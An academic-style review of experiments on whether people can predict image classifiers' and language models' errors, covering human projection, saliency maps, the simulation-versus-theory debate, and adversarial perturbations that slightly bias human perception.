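*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) reports the baseball experiment. Its 149 participants judged three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each picture. The classifier was right about 14 pictures in every block, so always expecting it to be right would score 14. Participants who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 in the three blocks, so they did worse than that strategy throughout, despite the feedback.

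Feedback helped much more with the question-answering network than with the baseball classifier. The question-answering network's answers followed strong patterns, and the researchers made these easy to spot by repeating a single question. Half of the baseball classifier's errors were baseball pictures it missed and half were other pictures it took for baseball, so no simple correction would fix a participant's guesses. Glasgow and colleagues had also chosen many pictures that the classifier placed close to pictures of the opposite class. Their participants had few errors to learn from, and those errors had less in common than the question-answering network's.

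Practice can also be too easy to prepare people for the test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained another group with montages of up to 16 pictures, all of which the network had given the same answer. These participants guessed the network's answer correctly 69% of the time during training, but only 42% of the time on the single pictures in the test. Looking for what the pictures had in common seems to have distracted them from the details that mattered in each one.

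### When explanations help

Computer scientists have developed many ways to show users what a network responds to. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. If such a map conveys how the network works, people who see it should predict the network's answers better.

The results conflict:

- Folke and colleagues found that maps raised a typical participant's chance of picking the network's label on natural adversarial examples from about 26% to 49%. Example pictures from the two categories raised it to 35%. Giving both was slightly worse than the maps alone.
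- Yang and colleagues found that maps and examples together raised accuracy on the network's errors from 33% to 44%, while accuracy on its correct answers fell from 85% to 79%.
- Shen and Huang found that maps lowered accuracy, by 8 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in the other.
- Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no significant gain from two kinds of map or from a chart of the network's confidence in its five leading answers.

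The maps may help mainly by making people doubt the network. A participant who assumes that the network labeled a photograph "barn" will reconsider if the map highlights the weathervane, and may then choose "flagpole". Shen and Huang had told their workers that the network was wrong, and the participants in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study had learned from feedback to expect mistakes, so the maps could help them less. Even in Folke and colleagues' experiment, the maps raised people's accuracy on the network's errors from 26% only to about the level of a coin toss. That is a large improvement, but it does not suggest that participants could work out which label the network had given.

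The failure of the confidence chart is more surprising, because the network's output did contain useful information about its errors. A small program trained on tens of thousands of examples predicted the network's failures with 81% accuracy from the probabilities of all 1,000 answers. A cut-off on the leading answer's probability reached only 60%. The useful information was evidently in the wider pattern of probabilities, which a chart of five bars does not show. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they also noticed that it was easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

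Glasgow and colleagues helped some participants in a different way, by showing them each picture's four nearest neighbours beneath it, meaning the pictures that the classifier's internal features placed closest to it. By the last block, these participants averaged 14.3 correct predictions out of 20, against 12.8 for the others. They did better when most neighbours belonged to the class the classifier would choose, and worse when few did, so they were evidently using the neighbours to make their predictions.

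The neighbours also made participants less accurate when they judged for themselves whether a picture was about baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 93%, and for one picture it was 56%, compared with 99% among people who saw that picture alone. Some of the improved agreement with the classifier may therefore have come from participants misjudging the pictures themselves.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for language models

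People recognise most photographs easily, so it is hard to measure exactly how difficult each one is for them. Mathematics problems allow a direct measure of difficulty, which is the share of people who get a problem wrong. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) used this measure to test whether people predict a language model's performance from what humans find hard, a tendency they call human projection.

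Their account has two parts. The first describes how people judge any solver's performance, including another person's. An observer assumes that the chance of solving a problem, p(θ, δ), rises with the solver's general ability θ and falls with the problem's difficulty δ. Success on a hard problem is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability.

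Suppose, for example, that a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak solver gets 80% and 20% right. If the solver succeeds on a hard problem, the probability that they are strong rises from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 75%. Success on an easy problem raises it only to 54%. Failure lowers it from 50% to 33% on a hard problem and to 20% on an easy one.

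This reasoning is sensible for people, and designers of school tests rely on similar models. The second part of the account is where mistakes about AI can enter. The observer knows how hard a problem is for people, δᴴ, but not how hard it is for the machine, δᴬ, and so works with a mixture of the two:

perceived difficulty for the machine = λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ

Here λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 0 the observer judges the machine's difficulty correctly, and at λ = 1 they assume it is the same as difficulty for humans.

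Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. On average, about 41 adults attempted each problem. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. How hard people found a problem explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

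Dreyfuss and Raux then paid people for accurate predictions. After trying each problem themselves, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved it, and another 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed with a problem's difficulty for people. Participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overrated it on the easy ones and underrated it on the hard ones.

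The shallower slope for ChatGPT may mean that people think of it as a very able mathematician, rather than that they project only half as much onto machines. A strong student's accuracy falls less than a weak student's as problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

In another part of the experiment, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and then revised their estimate for a different, hard problem. Much as they would with a student, they raised their estimate more after a success on a problem that was hard for people, and lowered it more after a failure on one that was easy for people. The fitted effects imply a gap of about 13 percentage points between a success on a hard problem and a success on an easy one, but only about 5 between the corresponding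 failures.

Participants had reason to judge by human difficulty, since someone who knows little about language models has few better guides. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that such projection can arise from limited information. Participants' predictions correlated with ChatGPT's results, though far less than predictions about people correlated with people's results. But people can keep relying on human difficulty even after seeing a good deal of contrary evidence.

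In a delegation experiment, participants made 60 choices between assigning a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems that people find easy and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. That policy makes no sense to an observer who ranks all solvers by a single ability and assumes that problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. Such an observer would conclude from the AI's advantage on hard problems that it has more ability, and would expect it to do better on easy ones too.

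The researchers presented the AI to some participants as a human-like "Morgan" and to others as a black box. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group and 15% of the black-box group chose the AI for every problem, while 55% and 73% chose the best policy. An earlier, larger sample showed the same drop in blanket reliance on the AI but no increase in the best choice. Many of those participants had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the sets by school level in the second sample. The increase in the best choice is less certain than the drop in blanket reliance, because it appeared only in the second sample, where each group had fewer than 60 people.

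### Errors that seem unreasonable

Projection can also involve similarity. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents. Dewey matches each user's question to the closest one in a prepared set and returns the vetted answer to that question. When it picks the wrong match, it gives a good answer to a different question. If a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where to install a car seat or discuss the best brand of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but the first is a mistake a person might make.

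The researchers found pairs of real conversations with the chatbot Dewey in which users had asked the same thing and received answers that other parents rated equally useless, though one was more reasonable than the other. They recruited 905 current or expecting parents, showed each of them three helpful conversations and then two failures, and varied only whether the failures were reasonable. Unreasonable errors reduced participants' estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the unreasonable-error group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the reasonable-error group (about 15 people) used the chatbot.

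Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as projection, because Dewey is accurate overall and measures similarity differently from people. But the participants did not know how Dewey worked, and chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food could well be generally worse than those that stay on topic. The participants' inference misled them about Dewey, but it may still have been reasonable for an unknown chatbot.

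### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extend what they have seen of a language model to new questions. A participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule that takes people from the observed answer to the new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that researchers use to test language models.

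For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For instance, a correct answer about a television comedy should not affect what they expect in arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation, which fits their own account, is that people see ability in mathematics as related to ability in physics, but much less related to ability in literature.

The revisions that people did make were fairly predictable. After training on the judgements, BERT, a small language model from 2018, ranked a pair that changed people's minds above one that did not about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the observed answer was right. BERT also predicted revisions more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

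People's expectations about a language model can be predictable and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, released in 2023, solved a puzzle about a series of position changes among football players but failed another that was worded almost identically. People who had seen it solve the first puzzle expected it to solve the second.

Because of such failures, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve advanced problems may trust it with all of mathematics, including single-variable calculus, while a user of the first model keeps to arithmetic.

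To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them against BERT's estimates of what people would expect. If b is the expected chance of a correct answer, and y is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for a question is:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) confident, so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

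Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when the stakes are high. Their data show this effect, but it is small. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so the simulated user gave each model roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. People's expectations seem to have matched every model's errors poorly, and GPT-4's only slightly worse than the rest. The estimates also come from using BERT to imitate people who had seen a single answer, whereas regular users see hundreds.

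### Where human difficulty is a good guide

Most of these systems are now old. The flat relationship between human difficulty and ChatGPT's results in mathematics describes one model from August 2023, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not present it as a general law. They do argue that the mismatch persisted in later systems, and quote Xie and colleagues, who found in 2024 that AI agents often struggled with tasks people consider simple and could do some that people find demanding. Models have since become far stronger at mathematics. When a model hardly ever fails a test, there are almost no failures for human difficulty to predict, and anyone who still gives the model a 65% chance on the hardest school problems is further off than the participants were in 2023. Whether human difficulty tracks a model's errors therefore depends on the model and the range of tasks, and can change with each release.

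People's sense of difficulty should work better for photographs than it did for mathematics, plausibly because classifiers learn from pictures that people took and labelled, most of which show things in their usual form. A straw umbrella looks odd to a person because such umbrellas are rare, so few of them probably appear in a network's training pictures. In mathematics, a problem is hard for people when it needs years of schooling or many steps held in memory. A language model's success may depend more on how closely the problem resembles its training text, which people have little sense of.

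When people can't predict a system's errors by intuition, they can learn to do so from experience, provided the system makes many errors of the same kind. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed in informal tests that people who had learned to predict one question-answering network could also predict another, but the researchers expected users would need to get to know a system again after every major update.

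When errors are rare, even someone who is good at spotting them can also be wrong most of the times they suspect one. Suppose a model gets 99 of every 100 answers right, and a user can spot 80% of its errors but wrongly suspects 10% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the user will flag 8 of the 10 errors and 99 of the 990 correct answers, so only about one in thirteen flagged answers will be an error. The user's predictions will be right about 90% of the time overall. Always predicting that the model is correct would be right 99% of the time, but would catch no errors.

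## Does predicting an error require sharing the representation behind it?

When people correctly guess how a network will misread a picture, it is tempting to conclude that they see in it what the network responds to. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People predict a network's errors more often than chance would allow.
2. They do so by consulting their own perception of the picture.
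3. Their perception would give them the network's answer only if they and the network used the same features.
4. Therefore, people and the network use the same features.

Zhou and Firestone nearly make this argument, but their conclusion is about features that people and machines prioritise "or can prioritize", which is a much weaker claim. Someone looking at a snakeskin shoe can notice the scales and guess that a machine might use them to answer "snake", without being tempted to categorise the shoe by them.

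People do beat chance on many images, though by how much depends on the foils. The other two premises are harder to defend.

### Other routes to a correct prediction

Participants have to look at a picture to predict the label a network will give it, but they don't have to base that prediction on how they would classify the picture themselves. An engineer who has just altered a photograph of a panda until a network labels it "gibbon" can predict that label with near certainty, without seeing anything like a gibbon in the photograph.

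Participants in experiments don't have that inside knowledge, but they can still predict a network's errors without classifying images as it does. One way is to notice a visible cue, such as the golden colour that makes "bagel" a better guess than "pinwheel". If the network also responds to the colour, the person and the network share a sensitivity to it. But the person is using the colour as a hint about what a machine might answer, and wouldn't call every golden object a bagel.

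Ruling out options is even easier, since a participant only needs to see what the picture does not resemble. Base rates can make the picture almost irrelevant. Anyone who knew that a question-answering network usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" could predict most of its answers to that question without seeing the picture.

Finally, people can predict errors from a theory of the machine, such as the idea that it relies on texture or ignores the background. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, the blog post on Zhou and Firestone's data, points out that the experimenters had told participants the machine misread each altered digit. Participants were therefore looking for whatever could have caused a mistake, rather than deciding what the digit looked like to them. Success would show that people can work out what misleads a machine, not that they process images as it does.

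The same post argues against counting images that plainly show the named object, such as the "chainlink fence" and the "monarch butterfly", as evidence. Agreement between people and a network on these images shows that the network has learned something about how fences and butterflies look, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs had already shown that.

### Simulation and theory

Philosophers have debated a similar question about how people understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes two accounts of "mindreading", the ability to represent and reason about other people's mental states. According to the theory account, people rely on a largely unconscious body of knowledge about minds, which might include the rule that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. According to the simulation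 account, people can often do without such rules. For example, a chess player can predict an opponent's move by imagining being in the opponent's position, deciding what to do, and attributing that decision to the opponent.

The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an example from the philosophers Stich and Nichols (1992). One can predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by building a model and testing it. A person who simulates someone else uses their own mind as the model.

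A model is only useful if it behaves like the thing it stands for. In 1987, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this problem with the example of someone pretending to be a suspension bridge in the wind. Whatever the person imagines the bridge doing must come from their knowledge of physics, so the pretence adds nothing. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, who defend the simulation account, agreed about bridges but argued that people can predict other people by simulation. If the target is similar enough to the predictor in the relevant respects, the predictor can run their own mental process and use the result as the prediction, without a theory of how the process works.

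Only simulation, therefore, bears on whether people and networks share representations. A person can predict a network's answer from a theory if they have true beliefs about the network, but to predict it reliably by simulation, their own perception has to work like the network in the relevant respect, whether or not they know that it does. When another philosopher, Frank Jackson, objected that simulators must at least assume they resemble their target, defenders of simulation replied that salt doesn't need to know chemistry to dissolve in water. Participants with no opinion about how networks work could therefore still simulate one successfully.

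However, the prediction experiments are supposed to help settle whether a network is more like another person or more like a bridge, so it would be circular to infer from participants' success that they must have been simulating. Some other sign of simulation is needed, and the encyclopedia describes one. People who simulate have to set aside their own beliefs and preferences, which takes effort, so they often attribute to others what they would think themselves. For example, people tend to assume that others know what they themselves know.

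By this standard, people seem to simulate classifiers when they look at ordinary photographs, because they usually expect the network to give the label they would give. But this leads them to predict the wrong label whenever the network makes an error they would not make. If a network labels a photograph of a bird "sundial", for example, a person's own recognition process will produce "bird", so they can predict "sundial" only by departing from their own answer.

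Simulation could still help in a weaker way if the bird's shadow reminds the person of a sundial. The person and the network might then share an impression of similarity, but they would disagree about what the photograph shows. Predicting an obvious error therefore can't show that people and networks categorise that picture alike. Fooling images, however, have no obvious correct label, so a person's own best guess may match the network's answer.

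In *Cognitive penetrability, rationality and restricted simulation*, Stich and Nichols accept that "actual-situation-simulation" clearly exists, but regard simulation driven by pretence as controversial. The "What is this?" version of Zhou and Firestone's task fits the first kind, since participants faced much the same task as the network and didn't need to pretend. Participants told to "think like a machine" may have had to pretend, but the two versions gave nearly identical results, so it is unclear whether they did.

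Many philosophers now think that people use both simulation and theory. A participant could start from their own impression and correct it with a hunch about machines. *Second Thoughts on Simulation* uses "theory" broadly enough to include knowledge that doesn't take the form of general laws, so a rough idea that machines rely on colour could count as theory. An agreement rate alone can't show how much participants used each method.

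### The same answer from different features

Even someone who simulates a network can reach its answer from different features, as when one system labels anything yellow "banana" and another labels anything curved "banana". Shared features are therefore not necessary for a person's perception to match the network's answer. At most, they make a match more likely. The argument is then probabilistic, and its strength depends on how often people would succeed without sharing the network's features.

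Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. Let S be the hypothesis that people and the network share the relevant features, and suppose S starts out as likely as not. After people succeed on a prediction test, the probability of S is:

P(S | success) = P(success | S) / [P(success | S) + P(success | not S)]

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that, with random foils, people would succeed 90% of the time if they shared the network's features and 70% of the time if they did not, because colour and elimination would usually be enough. Success would then raise the probability that they share those features from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.70), or about 56%. If the success rates with hard foils were 80% and 30%, success would raise it from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.30), or about 73%.

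The harder test is more informative, even though people who share the network's features are less likely to pass it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the chance of passing for people who share those features and the chance for people who don't. This ratio is about 1.3 for the easy test and 2.7 for the hard one, so about four independent successes on the easy test would provide as much evidence as one on the hard test. Repeating the easy test with the same images and more participants would not produce independent successes, because if colour was enough to pass the first time, it will be enough again.

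### When people fail to predict

Success is weak evidence of shared features, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that it is often also unsafe to treat failure as strong evidence against them. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" or loses track of a long sentence still knows English, whereas a person who speaks only English and can't follow Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge.

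Psychologists tell these cases apart by removing the suspected obstacle. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers show them objects resting on a surface or floating unsupported, they stare longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Similarly, apes may fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so human carers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so his failure to learn language looked more like a real limit.

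People also face obstacles when predicting a network's answers. They see sharply only at the centre of gaze, while a network can receive every pixel at full resolution. In his review of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, Firestone noted that participants given 48 labels to choose from often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read them all. Some may have missed a label they would have chosen.

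Comparing only first choices can also hide an overlap. Two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might answer "man" and "marble" without seeing the statue very differently, and each might have given the other's answer second. When Zhou and Firestone's participants chose among 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. People and the network could have noticed some of the same things, but people could also have produced this result by ruling out most of the labels.

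Firestone points out that a small child would probably score badly on a test of how closely a system's behaviour matches that of adults, despite having a human brain. The other reviewers of Dujmović and colleagues raised a similar issue about networks. If two copies of AlexNet, trained on different photographs of the same objects, agreed about fooling images only at the chance level, then chance-level agreement between people and AlexNet would not be evidence of anything special about people. The reviewers wanted evidence that networks differ less from one another than people differ from networks. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of a related bias, scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, which he calls "anthropofabulation".

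Failure is much weaker evidence against shared features when an obstacle would make people likely to fail either way. With the invented numbers from before, failure would lower the probability of shared features from 50% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 25%, with random foils, and to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.70), or about 22%, with hard foils. But suppose the pattern is too faint to see, so that people would succeed only 10% of the time if they shared the network's features and 5% if they did not. Failure would then lower the probability only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%.

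People could use the distinction to explain away every failure. A performance limit is a good explanation only if removing it would improve the result, so a critic can fairly ask for that test. For instance, someone who blames eyesight should predict that people will see the target once the pattern is strong enough to be visible.

Removing an obstacle can also reveal both a similarity and a difference. In one case that Firestone describes, researchers showed people and networks smaller and smaller pieces of photographs. People's accuracy dropped abruptly below a certain size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces using tests on people. When other researchers chose pieces using tests on networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped abruptly. Firestone treats this shared pattern as more important than the difference in pieces. But the difference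 matters a great deal for the question of shared representations, because it suggests that people and networks were relying on different features.

Firestone also gives an example of a difference that remains under a fair test. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge relations between abstract shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Poor human eyesight can't explain this difference, because people did better, and the networks chose between the same two answers as people did. The difference was real for those networks, which date from before 2020, but other networks may not show it.

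### Patterns that people cannot use

People might also fail to predict a network's answer because the network responds to something real that they can't use. Buckner (2020) considers this possibility in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*. Much of his discussion concerns experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who tested whether the features that adversarial attacks manipulate carry useful information.

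Ilyas and colleagues trained a network normally, then made adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool it. They trained a second network only on these pictures, with labels that looked wrong to people, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. The second network still reliably gave the correct labels when tested on unaltered photographs. It must have learned "cat" from features of the altered pictures that people don't recognise as a cat's and that also occur in photographs of real cats.

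Another experiment used a training set that left out the features an attack could exploit. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the features that make networks vulnerable also seem to help them classify images.

Eric Wallace objected that the second network might just have picked up what the first had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that information could pass this way, but replied that only features people don't recognise as belonging to the labelled object could have carried it.

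Buckner thinks these features could be real patterns in the world. Some animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three. A bird's plumage may contain a contrast that matters in courtship but that most people can't see. The contrast is still real, so another bird that responds to it isn't making a mistake.

The features behind a network's errors could also be artefacts, which Buckner describes as systematic patterns produced when an instrument interacts with the world. The horn of a passing train seems to change pitch because of the Doppler effect. A listener could think the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to estimate the train's speed. An artefact can therefore be misleading but still useful for prediction. To tell artefacts from patterns in the data, Buckner suggests training many different kinds of network on the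 same data, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be a product of any one design.

Either way, a person's failure to predict the network's answer would reflect a real difference between the features the person and the network use. It would not show that the network is responding to noise, or that its labels for ordinary photographs are wrong. The difference would remain even if the person learned to predict the network. A biologist with a suitable instrument, for example, could learn which plumage a bird prefers and predict its choice of mate without seeing the colours as the bird does.

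Firestone suggests that people might detect the regularities in some tiny perturbations if they could see them, in which case the obstacle is the eye or the screen. In Buckner's bird example, however, the human visual system cannot register the contrast at all. Amplifying a perturbation would help show which explanation applies in a particular case, if the amplified version still fooled the network in the same way.

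### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Withholding feedback would stop participants from learning a machine's habits during the experiment. Zhou and Firestone gave their participants none, and the next picture appeared half a second after each answer. Their participants' improvement with the static-like images therefore can't have come from learning which answers were right. Participants could still rely on ideas about machines that they had before the experiment. A study without feedback can't rule this out, but it could ask participants what they think the machine bases its answers on and check whether those beliefs would have produced the same predictions.

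Hard foils make it less useful for people to guess the network's answer from colour or by elimination. To avoid the "double-dipping" that Firestone objected to, experimenters could collect labels from a separate group, set a rule for selecting foils before the test, and check that each foil shares the obvious colours and shapes with the network's answer.

The same participants could also label the pictures themselves before predicting the network's answers. They should do this before hearing about a machine, ideally in a separate session. The most useful pictures would be those that a participant labels differently from the network. Participants who simulate the network by projecting their own labels will get these wrong. If participants still predict the network's labels for these pictures more often than chance, they must be using something else, such as a secondary impression of similarity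 or a theory of the machine. If they succeed only where their own label matches the network's, simulation becomes more plausible, though the participant and the network could still have used different features to reach the same label.

New images from the same category would test whether the agreement extends beyond the original pictures. Experimenters could show participants several patterns that a network labels "volcano", then ask about new ones. Some of the new patterns should lack the orange glow but still get the label "volcano" from the network, and others should have the glow but get a different label. Participants who rely on colour would get both kinds wrong, while those who use the network's features should get both right. Dujmović and colleagues ran a simpler version when they compared the best and worst fooling images for each label. That comparison used only extremes, so new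 images drawn at random from everything the network gives the same label would provide a fairer estimate of how far people and networks agree.

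## Do images altered to fool networks also sway people?

In a prediction task, people guess what a machine answered, so they can succeed by reasoning about machines even if they see nothing the way the machine does. Other experiments ask people only for their own answer. An attacker alters a photograph of a dog until networks label it "cat", and someone who knows nothing about the attack says whether the animal is a dog or a cat. If people answer "cat" more often because of the alteration, it has changed how they classify the picture, and we don't need to assume anything about their beliefs about machines to explain the change.

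Altering a picture of a dog may simply make the dog harder to recognize, so experimenters have to show that people's answers shift towards the attacker's chosen category and not just away from "dog". Even then, the person and the network could reach the same answer from different features, as they could when both are correct.

It is also unclear what counts as fooling a person. If an error meant a departure from human judgement, people could never make one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore compared each answer with the label people had given the unaltered picture. This works only if the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows, which is harder to assume when larger alterations are allowed.

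### Brief glimpses

An attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer from networks to people and took three steps to make it more likely.

The researchers attacked ten networks at once, because earlier work had found that a perturbation made to fool five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. They put a simulated retina in front of each network, a layer that blurs the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The blurring kept the attack from relying on fine detail that people could not see.

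The 38 participants also saw each picture for only about 70 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. At that speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a slight influence from the alterations can show up in their accuracy. There is also little time for signals to travel back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. Researchers think this makes the brain work more like the networks in the experiment, which pass signals only forward.

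In each session, participants sorted pictures into two categories, such as cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations could change each colour value by up to 32 of its 255 levels, which is enough to notice. As a control, the experimenters turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version had the same strength and patterns, but the patterns no longer lined up with the object. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks that had not been used in the attack on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while upright perturbations succeeded against those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

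People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues included this experiment in their 2023 paper and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The evidence was weakest for spiders and snakes.

Extra errors on dogs do not show that the dogs looked like cats, so Elsayed and colleagues added trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, they used a slightly larger budget of 40 to alter a picture of an aeroplane so that networks would call it a dog, then asked participants whether it showed a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of categories, participants chose the targeted category more than half the time. They answered fastest for spiders and snakes, the pair with the strongest effect, which suggests that they were not just guessing.

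Veerabadran and colleagues also questioned the main result because a perturbation that lines up with the picture might cover the parts that distinguish a dog from a cat, while the flipped version misses them. When they repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls, so hiding those parts may explain some of the original effect. It poorly explains the trials where both options were wrong, because hiding part of an aeroplane should not make people prefer "dog" to "cat".

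### Comparing two copies of a photograph

With enough time, people nearly always name the object in the original photograph, which hides any influence of the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asking which looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies show the same object, so even a weak influence of the perturbation can affect the choice. Participants could look for as long as they liked.

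The perturbations came from an attack on six networks, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Because people would view the pictures online on different screens and from different distances, the researchers designed the perturbations to keep working when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each of three experiments:

- **More or less of the true category.** One copy of a cat photograph carried a perturbation that made networks more confident it was a cat, and the other a perturbation that made them less confident. People chose the first copy about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance.
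- **A perturbation against its mirror image.** One copy of a photograph carried a perturbation towards a wrong category, and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. The bias towards the unflipped version was about 5 to 7 points.
- **Two wrong categories.** One copy of a photograph of, for example, an omelette carried a perturbation towards "cat" and the other a perturbation towards "truck". The experimenters sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. The bias was again about 5 to 7 points.

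Each experiment makes up for a weakness in another. In the first, the attack might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the photograph. The mirror-image control rules out differences in the strength of the perturbation, but a perturbation can be more visible when it lines up with the picture. A separate test confirmed that the unflipped versions looked more distorted, but indicated that people did not choose on that basis. In the third experiment, people's answers depended on the question, so a general preference for the sharper or more distorted copy cannot explain them. However, participants had to decide which omelette looked more like a cat, and they may have understood that odd question in different ways.

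The instructions told participants to use their own perceptual judgement but also said that their answers would be compared with a machine's. Some may have tried to guess the machine's choice, but it is hard to see how any beliefs about how machines work would have helped them choose between two nearly identical pictures of an omelette.

The bias appeared for every target category, grew with the budget, and did not come from a few unusual pictures. At 2 levels it was very small but still statistically reliable. In the third experiment, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials at that budget, while a network not used in the attack made it on 85.3%. If each perturbation either determines a choice or leaves it to a coin toss, a rate of p means that perturbations determined a share of 2p − 1 of the choices, which is 4% for people and 71% for the network.

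People and networks also differed in which pictures swayed them most. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the bias each picture produced in people with the bias it produced in a network that had not been used to create the perturbations. The rank correlations were between 0.13 and 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The size of a perturbation's effect on a network is therefore a poor predictor of the size of its effect on people, even though it tends to push both in the same direction.

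When participants saw a single altered picture and had to name the object, they made few errors, even with perturbations of 16 levels. The perturbations had made one copy of an omelette picture seem very slightly more cat-like than another, but people still recognized the object as an omelette.

All of these targets were physical objects. Veerabadran and colleagues left open whether a similar attack could change a less tangible impression, such as how trustworthy a person in a photograph appears.

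### Does the network have to resemble the visual system?

Veerabadran and colleagues did not detect a reliable increase in people's bias when they added the simulated retina to the networks. They then compared two kinds of network to test whether the broader design mattered.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and combines the results over many layers. Its design is partly based on the visual cortex. A self-attention network, a design originally developed for language, divides the picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. The researchers trained both kinds of network on the same data, and their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

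Perturbations made with convolutional networks and with self-attention networks both swayed people. Participants made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with the convolutional networks and 52.5% with the self-attention networks, a difference that could have been due to chance. Since self-attention networks are less brain-like but worked at least as well, a resemblance to the anatomy of the visual cortex cannot be the main reason that the perturbations affect people.

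396 people compared two copies of a photograph, one altered using self-attention networks and the other using convolutional networks, both towards the same category. They preferred the self-attention version by roughly 10 to 13 percentage points. The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape. When an object's shape suggested one category and its texture another, they classified it by shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks. Their perturbations also contained more edges, often along the contours of the original object.

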